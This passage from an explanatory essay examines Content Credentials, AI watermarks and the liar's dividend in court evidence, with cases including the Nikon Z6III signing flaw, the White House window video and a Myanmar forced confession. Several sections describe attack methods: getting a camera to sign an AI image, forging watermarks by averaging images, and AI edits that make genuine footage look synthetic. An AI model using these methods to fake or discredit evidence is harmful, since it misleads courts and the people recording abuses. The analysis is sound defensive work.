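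The reply weakens as credentials spread, because each additional signed video makes the unsigned ones look more suspicious. Gregory opposed laws requiring the technology, and a voluntary system does avoid directly punishing people for leaving a file unsigned. But phone makers could raise the share of signed videos from 5 to 90 per cent just by switching credentials on by default. A judge who knew only that figure would then have a reason to doubt the villager's unsigned video, even though nobody had forced her to do anything.

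## Content Credentials and the Nikon certificate failure

If phone makers make credentials common, courts will have to decide how much a valid one proves. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and a public checking tool accepted it. In response, Nikon cancelled every certificate it had issued for the feature, so its customers' genuine photographs lost their credentials too.

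### From the camera to the checking tool

Suppose the anonymous phone video of the police beating had arrived with a Content Credential. On C2PA's account of the standard, the phone would have built it roughly like this:

1. **Assertions.** The phone records statements about the file, for example that it created the video and when. C2PA defines 20 standard types, and makers can add their own. If someone later trims the clip in an app that supports the standard, the app can list the earlier version as an "ingredient", so each edit adds to the history.
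2. **Hash.** One assertion contains a hash of the video, which ties the statements to this particular file. The hash can skip certain parts of the file, such as the bytes that hold the location.
3. **Claim and signature.** The phone gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the claim has not changed since.
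4. **Certificate chain.** A certificate links the public key to its holder, which may be a device or a company. A certificate authority issues and signs the certificate, sometimes through intermediate issuers that it vouches for. Web browsers check secure sites in the same way.
5. **Time stamp.** If the phone is online, it can ask an outside service to sign a statement of the current time. This shows that the video and its credential existed by then. Someone can also add a time stamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

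A checking tool then works back through the record in the order set out in version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026). It finds the latest record and checks the claim, the signature, the time stamp, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, the assertions, any ingredients and finally the content. It also looks for the issuer on a trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts. Anyone can create their own certificate and sign a file correctly with it, but the tool should report the signer as unrecognised.

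All of these steps test the record. If the phone's software wrongly treats a picture as one taken by its own camera, the phone will sign a false statement and the signature will still be valid.

### How the Z6III signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon added credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. According to Nikon, users requested a certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loaded it onto the camera. A week later, in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack reported a way around the protection.

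PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how a user got a Z6III to sign a photograph taken with another camera. He used the multiple exposure feature, which blends several shots into one picture and let users choose a raw file already on the memory card as the first shot. He took a photograph with a Z6III that had no certificate, then moved the memory card to one that did. He set the second camera to an overlay mode that favours the lighter image and took a new shot with the lens cap on. The new shot was black, so only the first camera's picture showed. The second camera signed the result, which passed the online Verify tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the C2PA standard.

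Nikon suspended the service on 5 September without describing the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack's first picture was a photograph of a screenshot, but he then wrote software that could put any digital image into Nikon's raw format. He made the pug with Google's Gemini, inserted the data into a raw file from his uncertified camera and repeated the overlay. His account appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The signed picture came out in two tones, which he attributed to his unfinished colour conversion, not to a limit of the method.

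Horshack got the camera to sign a false record of where the picture came from without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. If the picture had been a plausible street scene offered at trial instead of a pug, an expert who repeated the signature check would have got a correct result but could still have misled the jury.

### What happened to the genuine photographs

The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had one could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which would remove the certificate. Later in September, Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

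Revocation means withdrawing a signing certificate so that tools no longer trust it. Nikon could not use it to reject the pug and keep a customer's real photograph of a demonstration, because the same kind of certificate supported both and the signatures looked equally valid. An issuer might be able to separate the two in other cases, such as when a thief steals a key on a known date. Signatures with a reliable earlier time stamp can then still be trusted, and C2PA recommends storing proof in the record that the certificate was valid when the device signed. That would not have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw had been there since the launch.

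It is unclear when the revocation took effect. PetaPixel reported in September that Horshack's images failed verification if he forced a tool to check for revocation, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) dates the revocation of his camera's certificate to November 2025. Either way, PetaPixel found that the available tools skipped this check by default, and Horshack asked the developers of one of them, the open-source c2patool, to change this. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of the images months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

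The credential on a real Z6III photograph therefore failed in a strict tool and passed in a lax one, where it looked no better than the pug's. In court, most owners could manage without it by testifying that they took the picture and producing the camera and the original raw file. A lawyer who received the photograph from a stranger would have had only the failed check, and would have had to explain why it did not mean the picture was fake. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

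### Dates, locations and expiry

The Nikon case was one example in a study by Golaszewski and colleagues, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined several checking tools and versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. Version 2.4 appeared in April 2026.

They found that nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace it. When they did this to an image, the Verify tool displayed the altered date without a warning. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores it in the part of the file that the hash skips. A checking tool called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location.

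Someone who wanted to discredit the phone video could use both methods. He could circulate a copy whose credential gave a date after the beating, or a street in another city, and point to the valid signature. The lawyer would have some protection if she had hashed the file when she received it, because her hash covers every byte.

Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Lawsuits can last much longer. Walter Huang's family settled with Tesla six years after the crash that killed him. A lawyer who receives a signed recording should therefore run the check immediately and save the output, the tool's name and its settings.

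C2PA defends its use of standard certificates by noting that signed PDF files have relied on them since 2000. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is sound, but fault how the specification combines the parts. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on credentials for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence. According to its abstract, their full paper led to some improvements in version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Courts regularly hear imperfect evidence, so barring credentials entirely seems too strict. But a party who offers a credential should have to show which checks the tool ran.

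### Who could make a true recording fail

The Nikon revocation was a reasonable response to a real flaw, but it also shows that one company can withdraw support from many genuine recordings without looking at any of them. An authority that wanted to discredit a particular recording could apply pressure in four places.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What an authority would need to do | What outsiders could see |
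|---|---|---|---|
| Trust list | C2PA | Persuade C2PA to drop or refuse the issuer behind the recording, or make local tools use a different list | A removal from C2PA's public list, but probably not a refused application or a private list |
| Revocation | The company that issued the certificate | Order or persuade the company to revoke one certificate | The status of that certificate, if they ask about it |
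| Security level | C2PA writes the requirements, and the issuer assigns the level | Push for rules that hide or downgrade recordings from less secure devices | The rules, but not the genuine recordings that suffer |
| Checking tool | Its operator, such as Adobe, a platform or a camera maker | Make the operator change what the tool accepts or displays | A different answer from another tool, if somebody compares them |

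The trust list would be a clumsy way to target one person. Removing an issuer would affect every customer whose certificate came from it, and many of them would complain. C2PA says that any certificate authority meeting its published policy can join the list. The organisation is governed by a steering committee of technology and media companies, which had 11 members in September 2025. According to C2PA's announcements, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Sony have joined the committee, and TikTok joined in July 2026. A government would probably have to pressure one or more of these companies, or the makers of the tools. C2PA lets a tool accept additional issuers, so a state could add its own without removing anyone. That would make official footage look trustworthy but not make a bystander's video fail.

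Routine changes to the list can also affect genuine recordings. Early products used certificates on an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. C2PA promises that content signed while an interim certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older model. But it encourages tools to show such content differently from content signed under the official list, and viewers who do not know the reason may think something is wrong.

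Revocation is far more precise. Nikon revoked a whole class of certificates and told its customers. If a company received a secret order concerning one protester's phone, it could revoke that phone's certificate without announcing it, and a strict tool would then reject everything the phone had signed with it. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA's specification forbids the use of published lists of revoked certificates and allows only a protocol in which the tool checks one certificate at a time. Outsiders therefore cannot see from a list, for example, that an issuer has revoked the certificates of several people who filmed the same protest.

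An abusive revocation would often have no effect now because so many tools ignore revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues want tools to check it every time, which would have caught the pug image but would also let abusive revocations take effect. They recommend published revocation lists because these protect privacy better. The lists would also help outsiders detect abuse, especially if issuers had to give a date and reason for each entry.

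Security levels could do unintended harm. A certificate authority assesses a product's design and the condition of the device, then writes a level into the certificate. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) find that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that trustworthy capture needs secure hardware inside the device. They suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. They would still show records from offline devices that pass the checks, but in a way that discourages viewers from relying on them too much. Viewers might then trust a bystander's genuine recording, made on a cheap phone with no signal, less than police footage.

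Young and colleagues recognise that people may discredit authentic media that lacks provenance, and they ask the industry to work on how tools display results. They also suggest giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that the public does not see. In the phone video case, the police would probably qualify as investigators. The man suing them would need the same access, or the officer's side could examine evidence about the clip that the man's lawyer could not.

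The levels are only as reliable as the assessment behind them. C2PA says that an Administering Authority vets products against stringent requirements before listing them as conforming. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on what companies reported about themselves, that nobody examined the source code or how the product worked, and that checking tools had no defined security requirements. Their detailed analysis covered an early version, and the programme may since have become stricter. A lawyer could reasonably ask what evidence an issuer had seen before giving a camera a high level.

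Checking tools are the easiest point for an outsider to test, since anyone can run the same file through two of them. But explaining why the answers differ takes some expertise, and most viewers will see only the result on the platform they use. The same company can also hold several of these controls. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still photographs in its cameras and provides information for verifying them, including a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a picture on a screen. Sony also co-chairs the C2PA steering committee. A news agency might find that combination convenient, but a person whose evidence contradicted a Sony photograph would want a check that Sony did not run.

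### Whether a credential can identify the person filming

The C2PA standard does not require the photographer's name. The signer can be a device or a service, and the standard no longer defines how a record must express someone's identity. Anyone who wants to include an identity can use a separate specification. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes this change as shifting identity outside the core standard.

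A record without a name may still be traceable. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) explains that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a device or user. Nikon emailed its registered customers individually, so it knew who they were. Paquin, a contributor to the Microsoft report, gives the example of a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency. She wants to show which agency she works for without revealing who she is. The agency does not want to be able to identify her either, because a government could then force it to do so. Paquin explores methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity, but the maker of an ordinary phone has little reason to adopt the most protective ones.

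WITNESS published seven scenarios of this kind in July 2026, in a report on surveillance risk announced in *Trustworthy by Design*. The report argues that technical standards cannot prevent these harms without rules on how companies and governments use the systems. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, describes some of the scenarios. In one, a government traces a documentary maker or social media creator who has criticised it. In another, someone misses out on a role for having verified online content that a government considered ideologically out of line. People who check footage could therefore be harmed, as well as those who film it.

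Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report's warning that provenance infrastructure "links identity to specific digital content with cryptographic precision". Several years of signed files could show where a person had been and what they filmed. People who check credentials may also leave a record without knowing it. The revocation check could add to this, because the tool has to send a request about a particular certificate, and whoever answers it learns that someone is interested in that certificate.

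The scenarios are hypothetical. C2PA says in its harms assessment that its task force considered the severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact of possible harms, drawing on WITNESS's consultations around the world. The two documents are therefore not independent evidence, but they show that C2PA knew about the danger. The assessment does not control how a phone maker stores customer records or responds to a police request.

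A credential on the phone video might have solved the man's main problem. His lawyer could have asked a court to order the issuer to identify the phone's owner, who could then have testified to filming the beating. But the police could have made the same request, and the sender may have sent the clip anonymously to hide their identity from the police.

### Cross-examining a credential

No reported trial outcome has yet depended on a Content Credential, but British barristers practised on one in a mock hearing on 19 July 2025. Six barristers, three on each side, questioned the expert witness over four hours. He describes the hearing in Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025).

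The invented case, adapted from a real investigation, concerned an airstrike in Yemen. The prosecution said the pilot had bombed a site and returned at about 10.30 a.m. to strike again, killing at least six civilians who were trying to rescue others. The pilot said he had attacked once, at 9 a.m., when no civilians were there. The prosecution's evidence included a video with two provenance records. A Sony camera had signed the first as it filmed. An investigative journalism group had added the second afterwards, stating that it had verified the video.

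The barristers spent most of their time on this evidence asking how easily someone could remove a credential and how hard it was to obtain a certificate. The first question had little bearing on a video that still had its credential. It would have been more useful if the other side had relied on a missing credential, although some makers also keep a copy of the record online and use a watermark to find it again. The second question was more useful because it tested whether a forger could have signed the file. But a forger may not need to obtain a certificate dishonestly, as Horshack showed seven weeks later with a certificate that Nikon had given him.

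The expert deliberately left a detailed check of the journalists' certificate out of the prosecution's report, and nobody challenged him about it. He thought afterwards that he had been too clever for a training exercise, and he blamed the shortage of time. The omission mattered because the camera's record described a recording as the camera made it, while the journalists' record gave their opinion of a recording they had received. The expert also noticed that the prosecution's evidence all supported the same conclusion but seemed somewhat circular. If the journalists had relied on the same geolocation and shadow analysis as the prosecution, their signature would not have added an independent source.

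The defence could also have asked where the recorded time came from, since a difference of about 90 minutes determined whether the strike was lawful or a war crime. If the camera had been offline, the time in its record would have come from its own clock, which someone could have set wrongly. A time stamp that the journalists obtained that evening would show only that the video existed by then, so it could not settle whether the pilot had struck at 9 a.m. or 10.30.

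## Making a real recording look artificial

The Nikon flaw let an AI-generated picture pass as a camera's own photograph. Discrediting a true recording may not require any technology. On 1 September 2025 a video spread online that appeared to show a person stepping onto a second-floor windowsill of the White House and tossing down a black bag. The next day President Donald Trump called it "probably AI-generated".

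### The White House window

The president's staff had already treated the video as real. When TIME asked about it, a White House official said the person was a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away (Bennett 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Trump had spent that Sunday and Monday at his golf club in Virginia, which fits that account. The press team gave several other outlets the same explanation (Associated Press, in Newsday 2025). The official never said outright that the video was genuine, but someone who thought it was fake would be unlikely to explain who was in it.

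Hours later, reporters in the Oval Office asked Trump about the video. He said it had to be fake because the windows were bulletproof and sealed shut, and he repeated this after a Fox News reporter showed him the clip on a phone. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may have been joking, but he described the liar's dividend fairly well. The White House did not reply when the Associated Press asked about the two accounts.

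Nobody has settled the matter publicly. Inal, Looft and colleagues (2025), in *Trump calls video of bag thrown out of White House fake*, wrote that ABC News had not verified the video. Hany Farid, the detection specialist, told them he saw no sign of AI. The shadows were consistent, the flags moved naturally, he found no watermark, and the clip ran longer than the eight to ten seconds that AI tools usually produced at the time. The missing watermark is the weakest of these points, since many fakes carry none, and the length limit applied to 2025's tools. Trump's claim about the windows had some support, because Michelle Obama had said on television in 2015 that they did not open. The best evidence is probably the staff's first answer, because they could find out who had been working upstairs and they answered before the president gave a different account.

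In the Tesla case, a judge could order Elon Musk to say under oath whether he had made the recorded statements, but reporters could not compel Trump to do the same.

Officials were rejecting recordings and photographs in this way before AI made such claims plausible. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives examples. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In 2021 Georgia's exiled former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, released videos announcing he was back in the country on the eve of elections. Senior members of the ruling party called them deepfakes, according to MediaCommons'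 *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*.

### The Myanmar confession

People without power also reject real recordings. In March 2021, weeks after Myanmar's army seized control, an army-owned television channel broadcast a statement by Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon. He said he had given cash, gold and silk to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. Many viewers decided the video was a deepfake.

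KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?* quotes Thant Myint-U, a historian who had met Phyo Min Thein dozens of times and thought the voice was not his. The lips also seemed to move unnaturally. Viewers ran the clip through an online detector, which put the chance of a deepfake at 90 per cent, and shared the result widely.

Sam Gregory of WITNESS urged caution. The copies were compressed and low-resolution, which makes detectors less reliable and can make lips look wrong. A frightened man reading from a teleprompter in a bare room would also sound different than he would in a television interview. Gregory thought it more likely that the army had forced the man to say the words than that someone had inserted them digitally. WITNESS (2021) concluded that the video "probably wasn't a deepfake", and MediaCommons later called it a forced confession without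 qualification. The WITNESS conclusion is an expert's judgement, and the quality of the copies made a firm test difficult.

Phyo Min Thein later appeared in court as a main witness against Suu Kyi, Myanmar Now reported, and in April 2022 the court sentenced her to five years in the case based on his account. Her lawyers had said that she rejected his testimony as "absurd", according to PBS. His appearance makes it less likely that anyone fabricated the broadcast, but it doesn't show that he spoke freely or told the truth, because the government that called him as a witness had also detained him.

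If the army's camera had signed the footage, the Content Credential would have been valid, but the confession would have been no more reliable. The recording fails the last part of the *McKeever* test, which requires that the people recorded spoke voluntarily. Viewers should have considered that instead of arguing about lips and voices, but the detector's 90 per cent score gave them more reason to argue. The FBI's voice examiner in the Zimmerman case thought that people who knew a speaker were better placed than experts to recognise him in a difficult recording. But in Myanmar, people who knew the speaker were probably wrong, so a colleague who told a court that the voice in the phone video was not the officer's could be honest but mistaken.

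### Does calling a true report fake work?

Schiff and colleagues tested this in five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of these participants, 11,820 read about the incident and 3,467 watched a short clip of it.

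In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a false claim by the politician that the story was untrue. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Afterwards, the researchers told them that the politicians had not really made these claims.

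Two experiments used both text and video. The table shows how much support the politician gained compared with staying silent, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.

| Politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
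| Opponents are behind the story | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear gain | +0.14 |

In the 2021 text version, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Opposition also weakened among supporters of the other party. Another experiment found that the claim won more support than an apology and at least as much as a plain denial.

The researchers expected the claims to work by making people doubt the story, but the evidence is mixed. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments asked a vaguer question and found no clear effect on belief. Some participants may have just wanted a reason to forgive the politician. The claims did not lower trust in the media, which was already low. A fact-check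 could remove the politician's gain.

The video results are encouraging for the man with the phone video, since a bare denial did little against footage that people could watch, but they are at least four years old. A denial helped a politician against video only once, in the later experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. Greater awareness may explain the change, although the researchers also point to the elections held just before and to their use of a different survey company. None of the politicians in the experiments had technical evidence to support the denial, so the results don't show what would happen if a checking tool labelled the genuine clip as AI-generated.

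### How a watermark works

An AI watermark can provide such a label. Software called an encoder writes the mark, and a decoder reads it. According to Young and colleagues, the hidden information may describe the file's origin or may just be a number that points to a record stored elsewhere. A robust watermark is meant to survive changes such as cropping and compression, while a fragile one breaks when anyone alters the file.

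A simplified scheme shows how a mark can be invisible and still easy for a machine to find. In this example, a greyscale picture has one million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key assigns each pixel a plus or a minus. The encoder makes the plus pixels one level brighter and the minus pixels one level darker, a change nobody would notice.

The decoder has a copy of the pattern. It measures how much brighter or darker each pixel is than its surroundings, reverses the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and averages the million results. The average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative values cancel out. If a typical pixel differs from its surroundings by 10 levels, chance would move the average by about 0.01 (10 divided by the square root of a million). Even if compression wiped out nine-tenths of the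 mark, the average would still be about 0.1, ten times what chance would usually produce.

Commercial systems are more complicated, and many use trained neural networks to write and read the mark. But a positive reading from any of them shows only that the pattern is in the file, not who put it there or how much of the file a machine made.

### How a genuine file gets an AI mark

Young and colleagues call making real media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear real, a reversal attack. Horshack's pug was synthetic media made to appear real. The crudest way to make real media appear synthetic is to paste a visible "AI" logo onto a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues expect people to attack visible marks like this eventually, and they warn that laws requiring such marks may confuse viewers who believe a forged one.

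Forging an invisible mark takes more skill, because the forger must reproduce a pattern without the key. The simplified scheme is vulnerable because every picture carries the same pattern. If a forger averaged many marked pictures, their contents would tend to cancel out and the pattern would remain. With 100 pictures, he could guess the right sign for about 84 per cent of the pixels. Adding the guessed pattern to a genuine photograph would give a reading of about 0.68, which would pass any sensible threshold for detecting the mark.

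A company can make it harder to plant its watermark on a real recording by using several watermarks or a different key for each file. Young and colleagues recommend such safeguards before a company opens its decoder to the public, since an attacker who can query the decoder repeatedly may learn how to fool it. The company could instead keep its decoder private, but then the man with the phone video could not check whether somebody had planted a mark on a copy of his clip.

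Removing a mark is a separate problem, and recent experiments suggest that it is often possible. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 competition, which removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the pictures, and a 2025 paper in which ordinary AI editing broke marks designed to survive distortion. Removal and forgery together could leave a mark with little value as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of the disputed fakes carry a mark and only 0.1 per cent of the disputed genuine clips do. Finding a mark would then multiply the odds that a clip is fake by 900. If forgers removed marks until only 10 per cent of the fakes had one, and opponents planted marks on 5 per cent of the genuine clips, finding one would only double the odds.

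The easiest reversal attack, described by Young and colleagues, is to load a real photograph into an AI editing tool and use its "fill" or "erase" feature to make an insignificant change. The tool then adds a signed record stating, truthfully, that AI modified part of the picture, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. Some verification tools will show these details, but another might read only the watermark and report that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, without indicating how much of it is real.

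An ally of the police officer could do the same to the phone video by erasing a litter bin from the background and posting the edited copy. Anyone who checked that copy might see an AI label. The lawyer's hash and custody log would show that she had received a different version, and when. That should be enough for a judge, but by the time of the trial many people, possibly including jurors, could have seen the label without learning that the edit only removed a litter bin. A real recording could also get an AI label without an attacker, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without telling the user.

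Someone can also discredit a real recording by changing its date. Young and colleagues give the example of an attacker who edits the unsigned metadata of a genuine image of a current event so that the image appears old. Viewers who believed the false date could dismiss the image without thinking it was artificial.

### Microsoft's remedies

Young and colleagues' first remedy is to link the watermark to a signed record. The watermark holds a number that the checking tool uses to find a stored Content Credential. The tool then compares the hash in that credential with the hash of the file. They worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, which are approximate hashes that also match similar files. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the file either had a valid credential attached or had a watermark that led to a stored credential with a matching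 hash.

Comparing a file's hash with the one on record would defeat a forger who copied a mark from an AI picture onto a genuine photograph. The mark would lead to the AI picture's record, the hashes would differ, and the tool would not report a confident result. But when a messaging app compresses an honestly marked file, its hash changes too, so the tool could not report a confident result for that file. Young and colleagues also expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, which would matter a great deal if the opponent were a state rather than one police officer.

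Their second remedy is for checking tools to show which part of a file someone edited, with small images of the earlier version where possible. Viewers could then see that the AI label on the phone video came from an edit to a litter bin. This works only if platforms keep the full record and viewers open it, and viewers must still decide whether the change matters. A few altered pixels near a man's hand could make a phone look like a gun, while a repainted sky might change nothing important. A careful attacker would use AI to sharpen the officer's face instead of editing the litter bin, so that the marked region covered the disputed part of the picture.

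The third suggested remedy, having public tools show only high-confidence results, would keep weak watermark readings from being presented to the public as verdicts. It would not keep a trivial edit from making a real recording look artificial, because the record of that edit is valid and accurate, so the tool would show it as a high-confidence result. Only showing which region was edited would help in that case.

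The third remedy does little for a bystander whose clip has no provenance record. Young and colleagues suggest that if viewers come to distrust such files as credentials spread, tools might display a message that provenance "cannot be asserted", and people may need other evidence to judge footage of human rights abuses. Some viewers would probably think the message meant the video had failed a test. The remedies also apply only to tools whose makers adopt them, so an opponent could still cite whichever tool gave the result he wanted.

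### Separating the real parts from the synthetic

A trivial edit leaves a file mostly genuine and slightly synthetic. An Arizona court recently dealt with a different kind of mixed exhibit. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the 2025 sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video that combined real footage of her brother with an AI-generated figure that had his face and voice. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes the opening, in which the figure described itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The figure later told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

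Judge Todd Lang said "I love that AI" and added that he felt the video "was genuine". ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the sentence of ten and a half years was a year longer than prosecutors had requested, despite the talk of forgiveness.

In *State v. Horcasitas* (2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court found the genuine footage in the video permissible but the synthetic part not reliable enough, because it presented the sister's imagined statements as if they came directly from the victim, Pelkey. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the prosecutors had argued that the video accurately represented Pelkey's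 character, but the judges replied that it was "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". This objection would presumably not have applied if she had read out the same words as her own.

The court held that disclosing in the video that it was artificial did not solve the problem. Lang knew that software had produced the speech, but he still treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart. The appeals court could not tell exactly how the video had changed the sentence, but it found that Lang had relied on it and that the hearing was fundamentally unfair as a result. Horcasitas had not objected at the time, so he had to meet a demanding standard to win on this point.

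The ruling concerned a sentencing, where the rules of evidence are looser than at trial, and it binds only courts in Arizona. It still gives the man with the phone video a useful argument. If an AI label on one part of a file doesn't make the rest unusable, a judge could admit the footage of the beating and disregard the background where the litter bin had been. But nobody in the Arizona case disputed which parts were real. After a reversal attack, the parties would dispute this, and the man would need an earlier copy or a record of the edited region to prove that the footage of the beating was real.

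The holding on disclosure is also relevant to labels. Lang gave a synthetic statement too much weight even though he knew it was synthetic. A juror could make the opposite mistake and give a genuine clip too little weight because an accurate label says AI modified it. Either way, someone needs to explain what the software did to the file.

### What authorities have done so far

In the cases from the United States, Spain and Georgia, officials said the material was fake. The accounts of those cases do not describe any official planting an AI mark on a genuine recording or citing a missing credential as proof of fakery. The detector in Myanmar probably did flag a real recording as fake, but it was the army's critics who used the result to challenge the army's own broadcast.

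The closest reported example comes from Iran. Young and colleagues describe a rising trend of people using the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic content, and cite a January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* by Mahsa Alimardani on how doubt became a weapon in Iran. According to its subtitle, suspicion of AI manipulation serves "those who have the most to hide". This is evidence about detection results and general suspicion, but not evidence that a government has forged a watermark or withdrawn a certificate to discredit a particular recording.

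Capture of that kind would be difficult to document, though. If an official successfully planted a mark, the recording would look like an exposed fake, and the person who filmed it would look like a liar. The planted mark would come to light mainly if someone had kept an earlier copy without it and could prove when they received it. Credentials and AI watermarks also haven't been common long enough to produce many disputes. For now, officials can deny a recording with almost no effort or risk. If viewers go on believing video over a bare denial, as they mostly did in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, officials will have more reason to look for a technical result that supports them.

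## Marks required by the state: China, the European Union and California

Officials who want a technical reason to reject a recording have had few marks to cite, partly because credentials and watermarks were voluntary. China, the European Union and California now require some marks. Most of these rules cover AI-generated content, but from 2028 California will also require new phones and cameras to mark what they record. In 2018, before these rules, China's courts began accepting evidence stored with the help of a blockchain.

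### A copyright case in Hangzhou

In July 2017 the website Ladyfirst reprinted an article from the newspaper City Express without permission, on the day it was published. Huatai Yimei, a media company with the exclusive online rights to the article, sued the site's operator, Daotong, in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes.

Daotong could delete the page at any time, so Huatai Yimei first sent its address to Baoquan, an evidence-storage service. The judgment, published in English as the Hangzhou Internet Court's *Hangzhou Huatai Yimei Culture Media Co., Ltd. v. Shenzhen Daotong Technology Development* (2019), describes what Baoquan did:

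1. Its server visited the page, took a screenshot, copied the source code and logged the time of each step.
2. It packed these files together and computed their SHA-256 hash.
3. It recorded the hash on a blockchain called Factom on 25 August 2017. Two days later the Bitcoin blockchain recorded a code covering that part of Factom.

The blockchains held only the codes, which nobody could have altered without rewriting copies held by many organisations.

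The court checked that Baoquan's owners were independent of Huatai Yimei and the newspaper, and that its capture process was automatic and hard to tamper with. It then looked up the blockchain entries and recalculated the hash, which matched. It held that judges should not set a higher standard for blockchain evidence because it is new and complex, or a lower one because it is hard to alter. Huatai Yimei asked for 8,700 yuan and received 4,000. Neither side appealed. A Supreme People's Court summary, *Hangzhou Huatai Media Culture Media Co., Ltd. v. Shenzhen Daotong Technology Development* (2019), calls the decision China's first ruling on the legal effect of blockchain evidence.

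The case was an easy test of the technology, because Daotong admitted reprinting the article and argued mainly about copyright and money. Nobody claimed that the screenshot was false, and a matching hash could not have disproved such a claim. The court also gave no weight to Huatai Yimei's choice of Baoquan.

### The 2021 presumption

In September 2018 China's Supreme People's Court extended the Hangzhou approach to all three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, according to Managing IP's *China patent*. Article 16 of the court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021) now lets a court presume that nobody has tampered with data stored on a blockchain since its upload, if the data passes a technical check for consistency. Sufficient contrary evidence rebuts the presumption. This presumption is narrower than the English one that helped convict the sub-postmasters,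 which covers whether the computer was working in the first place.

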